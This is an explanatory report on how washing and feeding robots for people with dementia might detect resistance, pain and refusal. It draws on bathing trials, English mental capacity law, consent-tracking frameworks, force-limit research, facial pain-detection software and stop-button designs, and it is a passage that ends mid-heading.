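People with dementia who do not want care may pull away, clench their fists or jaw, turn their head from the spoon, grab the carer's wrist or hit out. Bathing provokes this more than any other task. *Family Connect* (Iowa Geriatric Education Center, 2023), a handout for families, reports that 41% to 73% of care-facility residents show disruptive, agitated or resistive behaviour in the bath. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) cites a range of 20% to 40% for behaviour such as hitting, kicking and screaming among residents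 with dementia. The figures probably differ because the two sources count different behaviour as resistance.

Trained observers also disagree about what counts as protest. Gozalo's team measured agreement between its observers using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.85 for grabbing the carer but only 0.27 for calling for help or protesting, partly because some observers classed the same sound as yelling. Developers training a robot to recognise protest will need labels from people like these, and the labels will be least reliable for the quieter signs that come before someone hits the carer.

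A longer-running dispute is about whether resistance is a symptom or a form of communication. Many clinicians came to classify agitation, wandering and resistance to care as "behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia", caused by the disease. The unmet needs model treats the same behaviour as a response to something fixable, such as pain, cold or fear. Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026), in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, object that both views leave out the possibility that the person doesn't want a bath.

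Morris and colleagues analysed the language of *Bathing Without a Battle*, a 2003 training video that its makers mailed to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. The video teaches gentler bathing, but in their reading it never questions whether the resident must end up clean. When a resident in one clip refuses a bath, the aide says they'll give her a "wash up" instead, and she accepts. The narrator praises this as skilful, but Morris and colleagues see it as staff working around a refusal.

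The clip can be read in two ways. The resident may have dreaded the cold tub room and been glad of a flannel and a basin, or the aide may have found a word that the resident didn't recognise as the thing she had refused. The aide's response if the resident refused the wash-up as well would settle the question. Morris and colleagues studied a video, not carers at work, and they say they offer no method for telling which refusals are genuine. They also accept that some resisted care will have to go ahead.

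When someone resists while being washed, pain, fear and plain unwillingness are all reasons to pause, so the dispute over what the resistance means matters less at that moment. It matters more for the next step, because anyone who sees only symptoms or unmet needs will keep looking for a way to finish the wash.

### What changing the manner of care achieves

The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that Philip Sloane and colleagues published in 2004. According to the Commonwealth Fund, it took place in nine nursing homes in Oregon and six in North Carolina. One group of residents with dementia had person-centred showers, adapted to each person's comfort and preferences. Another had towel baths, in which the carer covers the person in bed with a large warm towel soaked in no-rinse soap and washes through it. A control group had their usual baths. Aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with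 the showers and 60% with the towel baths, compared with 7% in the control group.

Those figures measure change within each group, but NICE's *Dementia Appendix G* (2017) compares the groups directly, using the share of bath time that residents spent agitated or aggressive. That share was 8.9 percentage points lower with person-centred showers than with usual care, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. For towel baths, the difference was 11.2 points, with an interval that also included zero, though narrowly. Each group had only about 24 residents, and NICE rated the evidence as low quality, so the trial suggests a benefit but leaves its size uncertain.

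Gozalo and colleagues tested whether the training worked outside a research team's control. Between 2009 and 2011 they observed 240 residents in six New York nursing homes. A few staff from each home took a two-day course and then taught their colleagues. Half the homes started later to serve as a comparison. Observers who did not know which homes had received the training recorded what happened in each 30-second interval of a bath.

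Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, verbal protest and aggression fell from 19.7% of bath time to 16.4%. Physical aggression fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, which could be chance. The gentler baths were also about a minute and a half shorter on average, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for the old method than carers might suppose. Among the 101 residents with complete drug records, the share taking antipsychotics fell from 28.7% to 19.8%. The effect on behaviour was much smaller than in 2004, perhaps because the training was second-hand and many of these residents were less aggressive to begin with.

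Evidence for other approaches and tasks is weaker. *Effects of person-centered care at the organisational-level for people with dementia* reviewed programmes that try to change a whole institution. It found almost no difference in agitation across the five studies with the most consistent results (1,043 participants). For mouth care, which also provokes biting and clenching, *Continuing education interventions about person-centered care targeted for nurses* lists a 2013 programme with 88 residents but no control group.

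A gentler method probably reduces resistance, and a robot that can vary its speed, pressure and order of work should have the same effect. But both bathing trials measured distress during baths, not whether carers stopped when someone refused, so a resident who had given up protesting would count as a success.

### Pause, explain, change, return

Skilled carers tend to respond to resistance in much the same order. First they pause and take their hands off the person, because resistance tends to escalate when ignored. Then they explain what they are doing and why. Resistance is especially likely if the carer starts without speaking or argues with the person. If explaining doesn't help, they change the method. They might give a towel bath instead of a shower, put a blanket over the person's shoulders, or start somewhere other than the hair, armpits, groin and feet, which people defend most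 often. If the person still resists, they leave and come back later, or send someone the person likes better. The trials tested whole training packages, so they cannot show which of these steps helps most.

A robot can easily pause or change its pressure. Explaining is harder to judge, since a machine's voice may calm one resident and frighten another. Returning later should suit a robot because it has no shift to finish, but it could also come back every ten minutes until an exhausted woman gives in, which would be coercion. Morris and colleagues warn that if carers must always adapt until the person accepts, no refusal ever counts. A robot therefore needs a limit on its attempts. It might change its method once and return once, then leave the person unwashed and tell a human carer, who can decide whether the wash matters today.

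### When the law allows care over objection

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the rules. 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint* explains that carers have a defence against legal claims if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity for the decision and that the care is in her best interests. The Act defines restraint as using or threatening force to secure something the person resists, or restricting her freedom of movement whether or not she resists. A carer who restrains her must also reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

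The harm that justifies overriding a refusal has to be harm to the person herself. A busy rota does not qualify, nor does a relative's wish to find her freshly bathed. If a resident fights off a routine wash, missing it will usually do her little harm, and holding her arms would be hard to defend. If she has faeces on broken skin, a carer may be justified in gently holding her hand for a minute while a colleague cleans the area, but not in giving her a full shower. NICE asks staff who decide against a person's wishes to record their reasons.

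The rules are stricter in research. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids researchers to do anything a participant without capacity appears to object to, including by showing signs of resistance, unless it is meant to protect the participant from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort. If the participant indicates in any way that they want to leave the study, the researchers must withdraw them without delay. A trial of a washing robot in a dementia unit would therefore normally have to stop at the first clear resistance. This is a good rule, but it means nobody is likely to gather much evidence on what happens when a robot overrides a refusal.

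The UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the basis of the English scheme. Its definition of substitute decision-making includes any decision that a substitute bases on an objective view of someone's "best interests" instead of the person's own will and preferences (United Nations, 2018). The committee wants states to replace substitute decision-making with support for people to make their own decisions. In 2025, it criticised Finland for doing too little to make this change (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

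Where a person's wishes remain unclear after every effort to support her, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, notes that the committee has given little guidance on what that means. The English and UN approaches would agree about most washes that a person resists, because someone who keeps pushing the cloth away has made her preference fairly plain and respecting it does little harm. They differ over the broken skin. An English carer asks what would protect her, while under the UN approach the carer must ask what she wants, and her wish to avoid pain next week may conflict with her wish to be left alone now.

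### Whether a machine could meet the conditions

English law makes restraint depend on a reasonable belief, which must be held by the person using the restraint, according to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A robot is not a person in law, but this would matter little if a human could form the belief beforehand and use the robot as a tool. The notes give fastening a seat belt as an example of restraint, where only the person fastening it needs to hold the belief. NICE also accepts that staff can record recurring everyday decisions in a care plan. A nurse might write in the plan that the robot should finish cleaning a resident after an accident even if she resists.

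A general instruction cannot settle whether force is necessary and proportionate, because that depends on facts that appear only once the person resists. A nurse who gives the instruction at eight in the morning may believe that soiled skin is dangerous, but she cannot know that at ten the resident will be fighting because the robot's grip has twisted her wrist, or that the resident's skin will turn out to be clean.

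If a woman struggles while a robot is lowering her from a lift, the danger is a fall, which is predictable and serious every time. A person can therefore judge in advance that the robot should keep hold of her until she is on the bed, and that judgement will still be sound when she struggles. Authority given in advance could reasonably cover the force needed to reach a safe state, but not to complete a task.

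A remote operator might form the necessary belief during the action. He could see soiled skin and ask the resident what is wrong, but he would have trouble feeling how hard she was pulling, and a camera angle could hide a trapped finger. For now, it seems right that a robot acting alone should never use force to continue care that someone resists, and that a carer who thinks force is justified should come to the room.

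### Earlier wishes and the present person

Some people will have said what they wanted before they became ill. Two American legal scholars set out the main positions on how binding those wishes should be, and both discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thought doctors should honour it.

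Dworkin distinguished people's experiential interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones from their critical interests in living the kind of life they think good. Margo, who has dementia, can still enjoy a sandwich. But on his view she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so her earlier judgement keeps its authority. He called this precedent autonomy. If others ignore such earlier judgements, people cannot decide how their own lives should end.

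Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that healthy people know little about what living with dementia will be like for them. A competent patient can revise a choice as she learns more, but Margo could not revise her document once she lost the ability to reconsider it. Dresser also doubted that most people plan their lives as coherently as Dworkin supposed. And if dementia has changed someone's memories and concerns enough, it is unclear why the earlier person should govern the later one. Dresser thought carers should be guided by what the patient is experiencing now.

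Suppose a retired headmistress who was always immaculate wrote, "If I get dementia, keep me clean, whatever I say." She now screams when anyone undresses her. Dworkin's argument is strong here, because being dirty in front of visitors would have appalled her and may still damage something she cared about for eighty years. Dresser would point out that she is terrified now and no longer minds a stained blouse.

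The wash supports Dresser's position more than Margo's case does, because honouring the headmistress's note would mean undressing and holding a frightened woman several times a week, whereas honouring Margo's document means withholding treatment. The headmistress also asked to be clean, which carers can often achieve without a struggle. Her note is a good reason to try harder, with towel baths, familiar soap and a carer she trusts, but it seems a poor reason to use force when waiting would not harm her.

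English law makes a similar distinction. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a valid advance decision to refuse treatment takes priority over a carer's view of the person's best interests. A request such as the headmistress's isn't binding, although NICE tells decision makers to give such statements appropriate weight. The man with the stiff shoulder who tells a robot to keep going can change his instruction tomorrow, but the headmistress can't change hers, so others have even more reason to take her screaming seriously.

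### When a carer says continue

Suppose a carer is standing beside the bed when the resident pulls her arm back. The robot pauses, and the carer says, "Carry on, she always does that." The carer may be right, since some people with advanced dementia or stiff muscles draw their arms in when anyone moves them. A carer who has washed her every day for three years is better placed to know than a robot.

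A carer's instruction to continue does not by itself make it lawful for a robot to overpower a person's resisting arm. The carer is using force through the robot and must reasonably believe that the force is necessary to prevent harm. The same conditions on restraint apply to a relative with a lasting power of attorney, the legal authority to decide for someone who has lost capacity. The relative can also refuse care within the scope of that authority, and a carer who disagrees generally cannot override the refusal except to provide life-sustaining treatment or prevent a serious deterioration while a court decides.

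A sensible rule would let anyone stop the robot but only a few people restart it. If a resident resists, the robot should leave the resident's arm alone and let the carer finish by hand if she thinks that is right. Working by hand, she can feel how hard the resident is pulling. The objection is that this makes the robot much less useful for the residents who need the most help, and that a tired carer may be rougher than a machine.

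That objection justifies a narrow exception. Whoever is responsible for decisions about the resident's care could record that one movement, such as drawing in the left elbow, is usually a reflex. The robot could then continue when she makes that movement, using so little force that she can always pull free, and stop if she does pull free or cries out. The record should have a review date, because the same movement may later be a sign of an injury, such as a fracture.

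### How permission gets lost on the way

In a care home, the carer at the bedside often acts on someone else's instructions. A daughter with power of attorney may agree to "help with washing, but not if Mum's upset". The manager enters "shower, Tuesday and Friday", and scheduling software sends the robot "full wash, room 12". Each step is reasonable, but the daughter's condition never reaches the robot.

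Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, gives an account of this problem for robots that pass tasks to other robots. Published in May 2026, the paper represents the permission remaining after each handover as

C_i = f_i(C_{i−1}, δ_i, ε_i)

where C_{i−1} is the permission that the previous robot held, δ_i is the gap between what one robot meant and what the next understood, and ε_i is whatever has changed in the surroundings since the person agreed. The function f_i stands for how robot i handles the request. Haklidir presents this as notation for thinking with, and nobody can calculate it as it stands.

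The proposed safeguard first records who consented, to which actions, on which parts of the body or in which rooms, for how long and with what exceptions. It also records whether a robot may pass the permission on, which is not allowed by default. A second layer logs each handover. The system also calculates a risk score, Γ, from four quantities between 0 and 1: how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many handovers there have been and how vague the original words were.

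In the worked example, a patient has agreed to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. Three hours and three delegation steps later, a bedside robot is about to give her a tablet. Haklidir scores this at 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for the time elapsed (three hours out of a permitted eight), 0.6 for handovers (three out of a permitted five) and 0.3 for vagueness. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, so

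Γ = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.375 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.495

This score exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask her again before giving her the tablet. If she had only just agreed, the elapsed-time figure would be zero and the score 0.42, so the robot would give her the tablet without asking again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot does it without asking. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and the results depend on them.

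A more serious gap for personal care is that the score doesn't depend on whether the patient is objecting. Γ would be the same even if she were pushing the cup away. Haklidir acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet model withdrawal of consent, and that sending a stop command through several connected robots fast enough is an unsolved engineering problem.

Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, along with surgical incisions, and requires fresh consent directly from a human whatever the score. This rule is attractive as protection against an outdated instruction from a scheduling system. But the framework assumes that the original consent was explicit and freely given, and a woman with advanced dementia may be unable to give such consent. Taken strictly, the rule would bar the robot from ever washing her. If her daughter may consent in her place, the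 robot can have fresh permission from the daughter while the mother fights it off.

The paper reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often permissions degrade in real homes or whether the safeguard would help. Its most practical idea is the record passed along with the task, because "not if Mum's upset" would remain listed as an exception. The robot at the bedside would still have to notice that she was upset and stop without waiting for the scheduler to answer.

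## Detecting pain and discomfort during contact

To follow an instruction such as "not if Mum's upset", a robot must be able to tell when she is upset. Most attempts either measure how hard the robot is pressing or look for signs of pain in the person's face, voice or body. Neither approach measures distress directly, and designers can easily mistake pressure or signs of pain for distress itself.

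### Injury, pain and unwillingness

A sensor might be meant to detect tissue at risk (skin, muscle or bone that the contact could injure), pain, or unwillingness to continue. These often occur together, as when a robot twists someone's wrist, but each can occur alone.

Pain and injury don't always occur together during personal care. A man with no feeling below the waist may want to continue his shower while a strap cuts into his thigh and puts his skin at risk. A woman may find it painful to have her tangled hair combed out, but want her carer to finish because there is no danger of injury and she wants it done. The International Association for the Study of Pain's definition, quoted in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, allows for pain without tissue damage because it includes experiences that only resemble those of such damage.

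A diner who has had enough may turn away from a spoon before it touches him. He is not in pain or at risk, and a force sensor would read zero. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) models a related kind of discomfort that involves no contact. It penalises the robot's planner for straying from a cone that widens outwards from the diner's mouth, especially for straying upwards, where the arm blocks the diner's view.

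The robot should loosen the man's strap and tell him why, even though he has no complaint. It should comb the woman's hair more gently and check that she wants to go on, and it should take the spoon away from the diner. A robot that could detect only pain would miss the problems with the strap and the spoon, and it might stop combing the woman's hair when she wants it to continue.

### Where force limits come from

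Force is the easiest of these signals to measure, but someone has to set the limit. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. To imitate slow pressing, an operator used a crank to push a foam disc, three centimetres across, into the volunteer's skin at one millimetre a second. At the first slight pain, the volunteer fully pressed a handheld switch, and the disc sprang back.

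For each place on the body, the researchers fitted a curve giving the share of people who would have felt pain by the time the force reached y newtons:

F(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

Here x is the proportion of men in the group, and the other parameters come from the data. For slow pressing on the forearm muscle, β₀ is 4.14, β₁ is 0.25 and α is 0.26. The proposed limit is the force at which F reaches 0.75 in a group that is 70% male. For the forearm this is about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms.

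This limit protects people less than it seems to, because at 100 newtons three quarters of the group would already be in pain. Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile to match an existing industrial standard for accidental contact between people and the robots that work beside them. In personal care, the contact is deliberate and may last ten minutes.

The volunteers were also healthy and of working age. The researchers trained them to tell pain from discomfort and to report only pain, so the limits are higher than the force that causes discomfort. The machine measured only force straight into the skin, which the researchers think is the main cause of this kind of pain. A washcloth also drags the skin sideways, which can tear fragile skin.

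The results on injury are more reassuring. None of the volunteers suffered even slight skin damage, and earlier studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain. A healthy person therefore feels pain well before being injured. But the man with no feeling in his legs would have no such warning, and the margin may be much smaller for someone with thin skin who takes blood thinners.

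### How PrioriTouch sets and adjusts its limits

In *PrioriTouch* (2025), Madan, Lin and colleagues turn pain limits like these into comfort limits for a washing robot. They first surveyed 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Participants looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated home-helper robot and marked where they would accept its touch for practical help, in emergencies and for sympathy, using an outline of the body divided into 37 regions. They chose the arms and hands most often, and few chose the buttocks or genitals.

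The comfort limit for a body part b is

f_max(b) = 0.7 × f_pain(b) × S_r

where f_pain is the pain limit from Behrens and colleagues' table and 0.7 is a safety margin. S_r is the number of times people chose that body part, divided by the number for the most popular part. If the forearm is the most popular part, S_r is 1 and its limit is 0.7 × 100 × 1 = 70 newtons. The abdomen has a pain limit of 60 newtons. If people chose it half as often (an assumed figure), its limit would be 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 newtons.

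The forearm's 70-newton "comfort" limit is still high. According to the curve above, 44% of the same mostly male group and 60% of a group of healthy women would feel pain before the robot reached it. It is a reasonable starting point only if the robot normally presses much more lightly and the person can easily lower the limit.

S_r also does not separate force from permission. People may have avoided choosing their genitals because they don't want a robot to touch them there at all, but the formula turns this into a very low force limit. Someone who needs help washing there and has agreed to the robot may accept normal pressure. A lower limit doesn't help someone who refuses, because she doesn't want even a light touch. The robot should record refusals separately from force limits.

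The system's main contribution is how it handles several contacts at once. Suppose a robot reaches across a man in bed to wipe his far arm, with its forearm resting on his stomach and its elbow touching his shoulder. If it lifts its forearm, the elbow may press harder. The robot therefore ranks its objectives, which are to follow the wiping path and to keep the force on each body part under its limit. It satisfies the highest-ranked objective, then uses its remaining freedom of movement for the next, and so on.

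The man can change this ranking by speaking. If he says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software records a request for a small decrease on the abdomen and lowers the force limit there. The robot then pulls back to a safe position and tries different rankings in a simulated copy of the scene, because trying them on his body could hurt him. To fill each place in the ranking, the software estimates how well each remaining option would do there, adds a bonus for options whose estimates are less certain, and picks the option with the highest total. It learns from whether a ranking protects the part he mentioned and keeps forces within their limits.

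The pause averages about 52 seconds at first and falls to about 30 as the software learns. In the published procedure, the robot resumes the wash when the simulation has settled on a new ranking. The procedure includes no step for asking the man whether he wants to go on. Asking him would take a few seconds of the existing pause.

In simulated bed baths, the method exceeded the limits significantly less often than a fixed ranking did, and less often than a rule that always dealt with the worst excess first. Eight people with no visible mobility limitations then tried it in person, lying still while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven preferred it to the worst-excess rule, but average comfort ratings were close, at 4.82 out of 5 for the method and 4.65 for the rule. Ratings of how well the robot did the job differed more, at 3.06 and 2.53, so better cleaning may explain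 the preference as much as gentler contact does. The study doesn't show how the method would work for its intended users, such as people with stiff joints or sore skin.

### A fixed limit as a backstop

A newer system from the same laboratory at Cornell University handles force more simply. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that makes an emergency stop when the measured force passes a preset limit. Most of the work concerns what happens before contact. The robot keeps a map of the room, the people in it and its own shape, including any tool it is holding, and obeys rules such as staying at least 10 centimetres from a person while it cuts food. The controller lowers the robot's maximum approach speed as the gap narrows. A language model adds softer rules, such as not blocking the view of the television.

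Washing is harder to govern with rules about distance, because the robot has to touch the person. In simulation, the robot obeyed all its rules 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 66% of the time during a bed bath. Giving it perfect information about the scene raised the bed-bath figure only to 74%. In many of these lapses, the robot may have broken only the softer rules. The tests with real people covered feeding and meal preparation, and each scenario had five participants aged 20 to 26.

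A fixed force limit works even if the person is asleep, can't speak or has no feeling in the limb. But it can't account for a forearm that is sore today, and an emergency stop is a drastic response to a cloth that presses slightly too hard. An adjustable limit handles soreness better but depends on the person to complain.

A washing robot should have both a fixed force limit and a lower one that the person can adjust. PrioriTouch also accepts requests for more force, which is useful for someone who likes a firm scrub. A man with no feeling in his legs might keep asking for more, so the robot needs a maximum that his requests can't raise.

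### Reading pain from the face

Force sensors measure what the robot does to the person. To find out how she feels, researchers have mostly turned to her face. One clinically validated measure, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index, adds up movements of the facial muscles:

PSPI = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eyes closed

Eye closure scores 0 or 1 and each of the other movements scores 0 to 5, so the maximum is 16. A woman who screws up her face because soapy water is running towards her eyes might score 3 for her eyelids, 2 for her nose and 1 for closed eyes, a total of 6, without being in any pain.

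*SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) used 5,355 pairs of AI-generated faces of different ages and ethnicities to test the leading model for detecting pain in older adults' faces. The model compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person, so that it is less likely to mistake wrinkles for an expression. Its training data included videos of 95 older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia.

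AUROC is the chance that the model rates a random face in pain above a random face that isn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.729 on young faces, 0.663 on old ones, and 0.623 on older East Asian faces, which were rare in its training data. A picture generated from the words "in pain" may not look much like a resident with a sore hip, so these scores are only a rough guide to performance in a care home.

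FaceReader, a commercial program, failed to find any face in 12.4% of the pictures showing pain, compared with 1.2% of the neutral ones. For Black faces in pain, the failure rate was 29.9%, compared with 3.6% for white faces. A robot using such software must never take a failure to find a face as a sign that the person isn't in pain.

Care homes already use a tool of this kind, an app called PainChek. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* draws on 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents. The app scans the face for three seconds and checks for nine signs of pain. A carer enters the other 33 signs by hand, and the whole assessment takes about a minute. One of the signs on the carer's list is resisting care, so a resident who resists a bath only because they don't want one still gets a point for pain.

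Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, compared the app with PAINAD, an observer-rated scale, in 63 London hospital patients with dementia. The two scores correlated at 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement, such as from bed to chair. At rest, PainChek rated 86% of assessments "no pain", while PAINAD found no pain in 60% of patients. The study doesn't show which was right, but an observer relying on PainChek would take no action for many more patients. The researchers avoided observing personal care, so the result after movement is the closest evidence of how PainChek would perform during a wash.

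Mild pain seems to be the hardest to detect. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the PainChek app with another observer scale, the Abbey Pain Scale, in 103 residents of American nursing homes. The two raters agreed in 92.7% of cases of no pain but only 69.1% of cases of mild pain. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek. A washing robot most needs to detect mild pain, because it can still press more gently before the pain gets worse.

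Results look better where the pain is severe and the picture is clear. *Classification of pain expression images in elderly with hip fractures* reports a kappa of 0.683 for agreement between software and clinicians on 182 older patients. But the researchers excluded 28 of their 300 videos because the light was too dim, and a robot helping someone to the toilet at night can't avoid dim light. *Remembering past emotions* notes that glasses can also hide the brow and eyes from such software.

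### Voice and body signals

A robot washing someone's back can't see her face, but it may hear her groan. *AVPENet* describes a model that estimates pain from such sounds together with the face. Its test cases included newborn babies having their heels pricked and adults having wound dressings changed or doing physiotherapy, and the last two are fairly close to personal care. According to the paper, however, the model would need more training and testing before it could be used in dementia care.

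Other researchers look for pain in signals that a person can't easily control. AI4Pain, a research competition, provides recordings of volunteers receiving painful electrical stimulation. *Efficient Pain Recognition via Respiration Signals* (2025) reports that software reached 42% accuracy on this data using breathing alone, 49% using video, and up to 56% using video combined with a light-based measure of blood flow in the brain.

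For the 2026 competition, *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (2026) tested whether wearable sensors could also show where the pain was. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.815 for detecting pain and 0.552 for locating it. A robot touching someone in three places would detect pain but often fail to identify which contact to ease. A person who says "my stomach" gives the robot that location. The software also analyzed data in 10-second segments, and 10 seconds is a long time for a robot to press on a bruise.

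Pain-detection software usually performs worse on people whose data it wasn't trained on. *Towards Generalizable Learning Models for EEG-Based Identification of Pain Perception* (2025) used recordings of brain activity from 108 people. Traditional models did much worse on new people than on those in their training data, while the performance of deep neural networks dropped less. Detecting pain is also harder during washing than in a laboratory. Warm water, effort and embarrassment can all change a person's breathing and heart rate, and an electrode cap would be impractical while a robot washes someone's hair.

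These systems are not yet good enough to decide alone whether a wash should continue. They are more useful as a prompt to ease off and check, especially for people who can't speak. When a person can say how she feels, her report is still the best evidence of pain. If she says it hurts, the robot should act on that even if the software detects no pain.

### WAFFLE and the user's own threshold

Any detector that gives a score needs a threshold for acting on it. A cautious threshold interrupts the person more often, while a less cautious one more often continues when the person would have preferred a pause. Engineers usually choose the threshold in advance, but a feeding system called WAFFLE lets the diner choose it.

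Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, wanted a robot to offer each bite when the diner was ready. The diner wears glasses with a motion sensor, and a microphone at the throat that picks up chewing, swallowing and speech. From one second of these signals, a small neural network predicts ŷ, the number of seconds until the next bite. The robot then compares ŷ with a threshold τ:

- if ŷ > τ, it stops
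- if ŷ ≤ τ, it moves the fork towards the mouth

If the prediction is five seconds, the robot waits when τ is four and approaches when τ is six. The diner picks a setting from 1 (least assertive) to 5 (most assertive). The robot constantly updates its prediction, so it will stop a fork already on its way if the diner starts talking.

The predictions were fairly weak, off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 for always guessing the mean. With one threshold for everyone, the robot's choices to move or stop matched those in the training sessions 66.8% of the time. Using the best threshold for each person raised this to 70.0%.

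Even so, 13 of 15 participants without impairments preferred the system overall to a robot that came every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouths. All 15 used the middle assertiveness setting, and one complained of being smothered with food when they wanted to talk. Two people with motor impairments then tried the system at home. One chose the least assertive setting and the other the most assertive, and both were happy with the result. Any single setting would have been wrong for at least one of them, though two people are too few to show how preferences vary in general.

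A washing robot could offer the same choice for discomfort. Someone who hates interruptions could make it less sensitive to her facial expression, and someone with fragile skin could make it more sensitive. As with an advance instruction to keep going, the person being washed should choose the setting, and it should never override a clear "stop".

WAFFLE also shows the risk of inferring readiness from behaviour. The robot waits while a diner chews, talks or makes large head movements, and can approach when the diner is still. But a diner may also be still because she has fallen asleep or given up objecting. In the home tests, the robot stopped using the timing prediction once the fork was within five centimetres of the mouth, because earlier diners had accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths. This makes the last part of the movement smoother, but a diner who changes her mind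 at that point needs another way to stop the robot.

### False alarms in a ten-minute wash

Even a very good detector raises many false alarms when real discomfort is rare. Take an illustrative wash lasting 600 seconds, in which software judges once a second whether the person is uncomfortable. She is uncomfortable for 3 seconds. The software detects 90% of those seconds and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others:

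- real alarms: 3 × 0.90 = 2.7
- false alarms: 597 × 0.01 ≈ 6.0
- share of alarms that are real: 2.7 / 8.7 ≈ 31%

The software therefore raises about nine alarms, roughly two-thirds of them false. If a stiff shoulder made her uncomfortable for 60 seconds instead, the same software would raise about 59 alarms, and 91% would be real. The share of real alarms rises only because there is more discomfort to detect.

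These error rates are lower than those found for real detectors. Real errors would also cluster, since software that misreads one woman's wrinkles may do so throughout every wash.

Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the robot does next. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of responding to a false one and m the cost of ignoring a real one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and ignoring has an expected cost of pm, so the robot should respond when

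p > c / (c + m)

Suppose ignoring real discomfort does 20 units of harm and briefly easing off needlessly does 1. The robot should ease off whenever p, the probability that she is in discomfort, is above 1/21, or about 5%. If needlessly abandoning the wash and leaving her wet does 40 units of harm, the robot should do that only when p is above 67%. At 31%, it should ease off but continue the wash. These numbers are invented, but the less harm a needless response does, the more false alarms a person can reasonably put up with.

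If each of the nine alarms led to a 52-second pause like PrioriTouch's, the pauses would also add almost eight minutes to a ten-minute wash. Easing off for three seconds each time would add less than half a minute.

Nine questions in ten minutes would irritate almost anyone, so a robot could ease off at every alarm but ask only when the alarm is strong or returns at the same place. If the person can't answer, the robot could watch whether the signs of discomfort fade as the pressure drops, and call a carer if they don't.

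Easing off does not resolve unwillingness, because a lighter touch is still unwanted. It is also unsuitable during a lift. For lifts, designers need either a much more reliable detector or a different response to an alarm, such as slowing down and asking the person while keeping hold of them.

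## Correcting a robot while it is acting

Someone who can say or show what she wants can correct a robot directly instead of relying on it to interpret her facial expressions. She can press a button, speak, make an agreed head or mouth movement for a camera, or push the arm itself. Buttons and pushes reach the robot faster than speech but carry less information about what she wants.

Each of these also needs a body part that may already be occupied during care. A diner can't speak clearly with her mouth full, and a man halfway into a shirt may have his only good hand inside the sleeve.

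### Who holds the stop button

In early trials of feeding robots, a researcher usually had the most reliable stop button. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019) describe a large two-armed robot at Georgia Tech that held a bowl in one hand and put a spoon into the diner's mouth with the other. They tested it first with Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak after a stroke, then with students, and finally with eight other people with motor impairments. An experimenter was present throughout with a button that cut power to the motors.

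While the robot moved, diners could stop it themselves by clicking anywhere in the browser window. This suited Evans, who moved the pointer with his head and would have been slow to hit a small target. The click also made the robot return to where it had begun that step, which is better than stopping with a spoon in someone's mouth.

The robot fed the eight participants successfully in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure was an accidental click on the stop button, which was minor because the diner could ask for the spoon again. The button's large size probably makes such mistakes more likely. Several participants tapped the tablet more than once because they couldn't feel a click, and an extra tap might land just after the screen had turned into a stop button. One woman with numb fingers wanted physical buttons, while another with weak hands preferred the touchscreen.

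The robot's software watched for anything unusual, such as a sudden loud noise, and pulled the arm back when it detected something. Park and colleagues made this monitor less sensitive for the eight participants to avoid false alarms, partly because an experimenter was always ready to stop the robot by hand. The 99% success rate was therefore measured with a human supervisor present and a less sensitive monitor.

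By 2025, two American teams had given diners a physical emergency stop within reach. In both studies, researchers were also present and could stop the robot.

### The University of Washington feeding study

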